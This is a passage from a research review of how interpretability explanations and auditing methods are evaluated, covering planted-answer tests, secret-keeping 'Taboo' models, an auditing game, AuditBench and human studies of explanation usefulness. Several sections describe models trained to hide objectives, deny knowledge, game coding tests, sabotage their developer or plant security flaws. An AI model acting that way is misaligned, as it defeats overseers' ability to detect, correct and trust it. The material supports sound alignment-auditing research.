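Most tests of language models' internals score an explanation without comparing it to a known correct one. This is especially risky when the explainer can learn what raises the score. For instance, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked their agent's descriptions on the same measures the agent had used to revise them. Researchers can avoid the problem by building the target themselves. They give it a function, a secret or a habit, hide this from the explainer, and count how often the explainer finds it, much as others plant patterns in datasets.

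### Functions with a known definition

For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote over 2,000 small functions to stand in for parts of a neural network. One returns a country's capital, but "undefined" for countries in South America. Others take numbers or strings of letters, or measure how closely a word relates to a concept such as road transport. An agent built on GPT-4 had to describe each function by running it on any inputs it chose, without reading the code.

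For functions of numbers, the agent also wrote code g to imitate the true function f. The researchers compared the two for x from −128 to 128:

normalized error = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

An error below 0.1 counted as success. For functions of strings, the code had to give exactly the right output on ten test inputs. To test descriptions in words, a judge model picked which of three examples fit the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

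The agent's code succeeded on 33% of the number functions and 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions of the string functions scored 82%, because a vague description is often enough to pick the right example out of three. Overall, the agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed a small region where a function behaved differently, such as the South American exception.

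It also searched too narrowly, tending to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. When the researchers supplied ten starting words, two of them related to the concept, its success on concept functions rose from 56% to 89%. GPT-4 did equally well when it only read the function's outputs for those ten words and ran no experiments, so the hard part was finding a word that the function responded to.

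Knowing the answer also lets evaluators check the scoring. One function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 near x = 5.7. The agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which showed the drop clearly, but then wrote that the function falls between −6 and 0. Its code is badly wrong on about a dozen of the 257 whole numbers in the range and nearly perfect on the rest, so its normalized error is only about 0.04 and it would pass.

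Most of these functions have no internal workings to explain. For about 15% of the number functions, Schwettmann and colleagues trained a small network to approximate the function, but this determines only what the network computes, not how. The XOR networks in the section on interventions showed that many different explanations can fit one simple function.

A compiled network solves this problem. Software translates a program directly into the network's weights, so researchers know which component carries out each step. Miller and colleagues could therefore tell that three circuit-finding methods had only seemed to fail. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on compiled networks may not work on trained ones. Training a network to contain a chosen structure gives more natural weights, but researchers must check that the network uses the structure.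 Dingeto's training, for instance, kept some facts readable, but those facts had little effect on the model's behavior.

### Published circuits as the answer key

For ordinary trained models, the closest thing to a known answer is a published human analysis. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) collected six analyses of circuits and tested whether an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 could reproduce them. The agent received each circuit's components, most of them *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. It had to work out what each component does and group them by function.

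The agent could patch activations, see which tokens a head drew on, and use the *logit lens*, which converts an activation from the middle of the model into token scores as if it came from the last layer. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published ones. The agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the published analysis completely. Opus 4.1 did about as well when it read one fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component, but it was scored on its final answers, so it got no credit for testing its hypotheses.

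The published answers can also be wrong. One analysis describes a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

The agent may also remember the answer. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 about the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, it listed the heads by layer and number and gave their functions, without running anything. This was hard to notice when it worked as an agent, because it never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. For a circuit it didn't recall, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

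To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on the Mary and John task hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply. An agent that was only reciting a memorized answer would have stayed accurate, so the results did affect the agent's answers. But at α = 0.7 the results were mostly noise. The agent may still have found the pattern in them, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

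Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the size of the change serves as a distance between them. Each head then gets a *silhouette score*:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, s is 0.6. Across five tasks, the published groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groupings between −0.13 and 0.07. So even the published groups are only loosely separated. The score also doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about each group, so a good grouping with false descriptions would still score well.

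### Models that keep a secret

Researchers who plant a new answer don't have to worry that the explainer has read it somewhere. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each copy learned from conversations in which an assistant gives hints about one word, such as "smile". The word appears nowhere in those conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it.

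The table gives the share of models for which each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | Uses internals | Word found |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | No | 0% |
| Use prompts designed to trick the model | No | 17.5% |
| Begin the model's reply with "My secret word is" | No | 15% |
| The same, after three rounds of the game | No | 70% |
| Have another model guess from the hints | No | 95% |
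| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | Yes | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | Yes | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 55% |

The best method is to read the hints. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight because a model with a hidden objective wouldn't produce hints about it. That is reasonable, but tests on these models still can't show that an auditor needs access to a model's internals.

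A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two secrets that are harder to guess from a conversation. One model follows encoded instructions but won't reveal them. Another gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller model that received one exchange, with or without a tool's output.

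On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the auditor in most cases. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original model, which hadn't learned the secret. The results didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, except with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools were therefore detecting something added by training on the secret.

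When the auditor asked directly about the secret, writing the start of the model's reply revealed the encoded instruction or the gender over 90% of the time. Tools that read the model's internals helped less, apparently because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret internally. Nearly every method failed when the auditor asked the Taboo models directly.

### The auditing game

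A secret word is much simpler than a hidden objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it, in what they called an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of this model, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose objective was to do whatever it believed would score highly with *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

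*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Later work replaced the teams with AI agents, which makes the game repeatable. In those experiments, sparse autoencoders helped only if they had been trained on data that included the documents about the invented paper, so they may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text.

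Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic text only. Their auditing agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the game. To win, the agent had to establish that the target knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models, not just list the habits.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

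When the agents could search all the training data, the NLA also improved their results. It didn't help when they could search only the earlier part, which contained the invented paper. Those agents searched for "reward model" and found the paper almost at once. They did better than agents with all the data, which mostly looked in the later stages of training. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

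The 12% to 15% figure is hard to extend to an ordinary audit because the researchers applied the NLA at a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The NLA also started as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the invented paper too. It may have been repeating what it had learned, as Li and colleagues' verbalizers did. Applying the same NLA to an unmodified Claude 3.5 Haiku would show whether this happened.

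### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Testing tools on a single target can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviors such as flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behavior, two versions learned from example conversations and two from documents that described the behavior. The researchers then trained every version not to confess. In each pair, both versions imitated replies that hid the behavior, and one also learned to avoid the confessions it had made before.

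An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten predictions. It succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts, such as document openings for the target model to continue. These tools raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%.

Tools that read or changed the target's internals helped less, and only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering the target toward honesty did the most harm, reducing overall success to 22.3%, because the target often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent investigated them.

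A tool can also produce the right evidence without the agent using it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the best prompting tools, so even here it didn't need the target's internals.

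### Whether planted behaviors are easier to find

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give the strongest reason to doubt that these results apply to ordinary models. They studied 33 models with planted facts, habits or secrets, including Taboo models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

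δⱼ = average over texts of (activation after training − activation before training) at token j

The texts had nothing to do with what the researchers had planted, but the differences still revealed it. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the tokens most associated with δ included "Culinary". When a model trained to love cats was asked for a joke about a physicist, adding δ to its activations made it write about cats. An agent with this information did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general subject of the training, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

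Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted because every training example shared one theme. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behavior too. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft of their follow-up, where they trained the Taboo models only on data about the secret and tools that read internals looked unrealistically effective. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation. The same concern applies to the two larger projects. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models' behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely, and Anthropic calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment.

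These studies show that planted behaviors can leave unusual traces, but they don't measure how much harder natural ones are to find. Bazzani and Mossing come closer to measuring this, because they tested the same kinds of NLA on Taboo secrets and on things Qwen3-8B did without special training. The NLAs kept getting better at recovering secret words for most of training, but they got worse at dating a book. To save computing time, the researchers also tried averaging the activations of several tokens before describing them. The more tokens they averaged, the less often the secret word appeared, because it showed up mostly at the start of a reply. But averaging more tokens made the descriptions more likely to reveal that Qwen had invented a fact or a status, until the average covered more text than the invented passage.

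A researcher who tuned an NLA on Taboo models would therefore train it too long for one audit and average too few tokens for another. This still isn't a clean comparison, because a secret word and an invented record differ in more than their origin. For a better comparison, researchers could plant in one model a behavior that another had developed naturally, then apply the same tools to both.

Some methods that find planted behaviors also find natural ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviors also found natural behaviors in Claude 4, including what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody knows how many natural behaviors the agent missed.

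### Counting misses and false alarms

The main argument for planting answers, even ones that are too easy to find, is that researchers can then see every miss. In an ordinary model, if an auditor reports a hidden motive that nobody can confirm, the report may be false or just hard to confirm, and if the auditor reports nothing, there may have been nothing to find. A tool that fails on an easy planted answer probably won't do better on a harder one.

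False alarms are harder to count, because researchers know what they planted but not everything else the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so a prediction that doesn't match the planted behavior may still be true. Their scoring also counts a set of ten predictions as a success if one is right, regardless of the other nine. A future agent that had memorized the 14 published behaviors could therefore succeed 71% of the time by naming any ten of them, without interacting with the target. That is more than any tool achieved overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out before the benchmark, so memorization doesn't explain its results, but the benchmark could become as vulnerable to memorization as the published circuits are.

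Including models without a planted behavior gives a more direct count of false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. However, the saboteurs had not learned to conceal their behavior, and two benign models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

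Researchers can sometimes get a known answer without planting anything. Bazzani and Mossing's hint test and CHIVE both include cases where the suspected cause had no effect, which lets researchers count false alarms about natural behavior. Both work because the cause is in the prompt, where an experimenter can remove it. No comparable experiment exists for a motive that a model acquired in training, so planted cases are still the only ones where researchers know the correct answer about a hidden objective.

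## Ratings by readers and studies of people using explanations

Planted answers let researchers check whether an explanation is true, but not whether it helps the reader. Studies of readers either ask people whether an explanation is good or measure whether they do a task better with it. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, but papers often treat them as interchangeable.

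### Asking people to rate explanations

In a rating study, people read an explanation and say, for example, how convincing it is on a five-point scale or whether it helped them understand the answer. It takes less work to collect people's own reasons once and compare many explanations with them. When the reasons are highlighted words, the usual measure of overlap is F1, which combines the share of the explanation's highlighted words that people also marked with the share of people's marked words that the explanation highlights. Suppose people mark "dull" and "tedious" in "a dull, tedious film with a good cast", and an explanation highlights "dull" and "cast". Both shares are 0.5, so F1 is also 0.5.

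If a model calls every review containing the word "film" negative, an explanation that highlights only "film" is faithful but scores 0 for overlap with the words people marked. An explanation that highlights "dull" and "tedious" scores 1, even though the model didn't rely on those words. Overlap therefore measures plausibility. Ratings do too, because raters can't see what the model did either.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that these methods often measure even plausibility badly. An explanation full of medical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor would notice that part of it is invented. People can also agree that a post is hateful but have different reasons for thinking so, so comparing an explanation with one person's reasons penalizes explanations that give other good reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend taking raters' expertise into account and accepting several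 reference explanations.

There is good evidence that plausible explanations are often unfaithful. *Mind the Gap* (2025) had language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters explain their own answers on three classification tasks. The explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decision process. Some explanations named a change to the input that would supposedly change the model's answer, but making that change did not always alter the answer.

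In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and math problems. One group also saw R1's reasoning, which may not be faithful, and another saw an argument for the answer written afterward by a different model, DeepSeek V3. V3 could only guess how R1 had reached its answer, yet people said that 83% of V3's arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of R1's reasoning traces.

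The ratings were also a poor guide to whether people judged the answers correctly. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%). Some may have called the trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

### Judge models as raters

Researchers increasingly use language models as raters because they are much cheaper than people. Singh and colleagues warn about model judges that favor their own writing, citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had models compare chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other.

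The judges had some large biases that this average doesn't show. When comparing two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Padding an answer with reworded repetitions fooled GPT-3.5 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, though there was too little data to establish that it favored itself. These models are now old, so the figures are more useful for showing which biases to check for than for estimating their size in current models. Running each comparison in both orders, matching the lengths of the texts and using a judge from another model family help reduce these biases.

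Even without these biases, the judge would still be measuring how good an explanation seems. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) took forecast explanations that had scored highly on quality in an earlier study and tested how useful they were in five tasks. High-quality explanations were not reliably useful, and some hid a failing forecast by offering reassurance. However, the "users" were language models. The paper also cites evidence that judge models give ratings similar to people's on broad qualities but are less reliable when a rating requires expert knowledge or checking numbers. Someone would often need that knowledge or those checks to discover that an explanation is false.

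### Measuring decisions

A full study of use has four conditions: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model's answer, and the person with the answer and an explanation. The difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. The team achieves *complementarity* if

accuracy of team > the higher of (accuracy of person alone, accuracy of model alone)

*Overreliance* means following the model when it is wrong. Counting how often people agree with wrong answers exaggerates it, because some would have made the same mistake without the model. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer before they see the model's answer. They then measure how often people correct their own mistakes after seeing a right answer, and how often they keep their own right answer after seeing a wrong one.

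Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them correctly, and people have to accept or reject each answer. Suppose also that explanations make them 20 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Correct judgments | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

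People trust the model more but judge it no better. In general, if explanations raise the acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount t, and the model is right a share c of the time, then

change in accuracy = ct − (1 − c)t = t(2c − 1)

This is zero when c is 0.5, as in the table. If the model is right 80% of the time, the same increase in trust raises people's accuracy by 12 points, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A study with an accurate model therefore has to report its results on the wrong answers separately.

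### What the experiments have found

Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations of language tasks ranged from completely unhelpful to very useful. A later version of that work, *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), reviews eight experiments that differ widely in their models, measures and results. It also examines 53 datasets used in research on explanations and recommends only four for realistic studies. Many of the others have no real application or are so easy that people wouldn't need help.

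In one experiment, people with legal or administrative training checked statements against nondisclosure agreements under time pressure. Across 1,108 judgments and five versions of the task, people who could see the model's answers scored 10 to 19 F1 points below the model alone. When they received feedback after each decision, the gap was 10.7 points. Adding highlighted words made it 9.6, and adding influential training examples made it 10.0, so the explanations made almost no difference.

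A smaller follow-up used only cases that the model had supposedly got wrong, and people did very badly on them. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of these cases and found that 11 of the official answers needed changing. With the corrected answers, people's F1 on the 29 cases rose from 35% to 79%. If a model is usually right, many of its apparent errors may be errors in the answer key, and a person who catches a real error may get no credit.

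Meta-analyses give little reason to expect explanations to improve people's decisions on average. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes in which explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates that work, though its main results concern AI help in general. Over 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 cases that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results varied widely between studies.

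*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

The strongest evidence that an explanation can help comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group had no help. The other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without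 help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list raised accuracy by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Part of the advantage may have come from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out the steps and 15 when it didn't. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for this difference. When they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the steps had no significant effect, but this also excluded cases where the steps could have helped most.

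Spitzer and colleagues think that the steps helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw the steps, 63% to 80% of the time when they saw the list, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. These figures support the claim when the steps are compared with the list, but not when they are compared with the diagnosis alone. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group, so there was no complementarity. The groups rated the help as about equally useful, so ratings alone would not have shown the difference between the formats.

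Palod and colleagues tested more kinds of explanation, on people who could follow the arguments but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each of five groups had 25 high school graduates, who judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for correct judgments.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
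| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their table doesn't support this well, because both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points but of wrong answers by at most 4. Among accepted answers, the share that were wrong was highest with no explanation (47%) and lowest with arguments on both sides (41%). Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of less than roughly 14 points could easily be due to chance. Showing both sides is promising, but this experiment is too small to establish that it works.

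They also cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues that is closer to the worked example. In it, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while showing sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

Some studies report clearer benefits. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), explanations raised 20 volunteers' accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), members of the public interpreted radiology reports. On questions that people tended to get wrong without help and the AI got right, 89% of final answers were correct with an explanation and 76% without one. Following the AI was always the right choice on those questions, so the improvement could reflect either better judgment or greater trust in the AI.

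Information about when the model is likely to be wrong seems to be more reliably useful. All the AIs in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) were right 66% of the time, but their stated confidence differed in how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more the person and AI together outperformed whichever of them was more accurate alone. If the trend held across the whole range, replacing uninformative confidence with perfectly informative confidence would add about 10 percentage points to this advantage.

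### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure overreliance more directly by planting errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

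Training in AI doesn't appear to stop physicians from being misled by a language model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which physicians could choose whether to consult a model's recommendations. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians offered recommendations with errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free recommendations. Both groups had AI help, so the difference is due to the errors rather than to using AI.

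Neither experiment isolates the effect of the explanation, because the answers were wrong. A better test keeps the answer the same and replaces its explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in 10 cases. It gave clinicians the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the contents of the explanation without their knowledge. If a shuffled explanation changes decisions as much as the real one, clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

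Persuasive explanations can also lead people to trust wrong answers. The more than 200 participants in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers with ordinary ones.

### Whether usefulness is the right standard

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a position paper that a model's explanations of its own answers are highly plausible and their faithfulness is questionable, but they can still be very useful for making decisions. They suggest treating such explanations as arguments for people to examine. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Studies would then compare giving these explanations with giving none, measuring accuracy, time, workload and harmful decisions to overrule the model. Sarkar (2024) makes a similar case in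 *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calling these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe, and valuing them for encouraging critical thinking.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems to conflict with judging explanations as arguments, but whether it does depends on what the explanation is about. A doctor can check a claim about a scan by looking at the scan, even if the claim had nothing to do with the model's diagnosis. But when an explanation says debt was the reason for a refusal, the bank's applicant can't check whether that was the real reason.

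The main objection to judging explanations by their usefulness is that an explanation can help its reader while hiding what the model is doing. Suppose a coding model plants a security flaw in one program in a thousand and explains all the others clearly. Programmers would work faster and make fewer mistakes with its explanations, so the explanations would score well in a study of usefulness. But for someone trying to catch the flaw, only a faithful explanation of the flawed program matters.

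Guo and colleagues' framework partly answers this, because it defines an explanation's value by the decision it is meant to improve. The disagreement is then largely about whose decision should be used to judge the explanations. If the decision is whether to use the coding model at all, explanations that help programmers but conceal the flaw have little value or even do harm.

Their mathematics also shows why explanations need a human limitation to overcome. Let R be the best average result that a perfectly rational reader could achieve with the information available, x the input, ŷ the model's answer and z an explanation computed from them. Then

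R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader, who already knows how inputs and answers relate to the truth. Real people don't know this, so an explanation can help them use information they already have. An auditor is especially far from this ideal because they are trying to find out how the model's answers relate to its hidden reasons.

Guo and colleagues recommend that, before running a study, researchers calculate the most a decision could improve. In their medical example, using a patient's details perfectly would improve the result by about 25% over the best policy that ignores them. If the possible improvement is tiny, a study that finds no benefit is weak evidence about the explanation. But this calculation requires cases where the truth is known. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, but for hidden motives, the truth is known only in cases where researchers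 planted the motive themselves.
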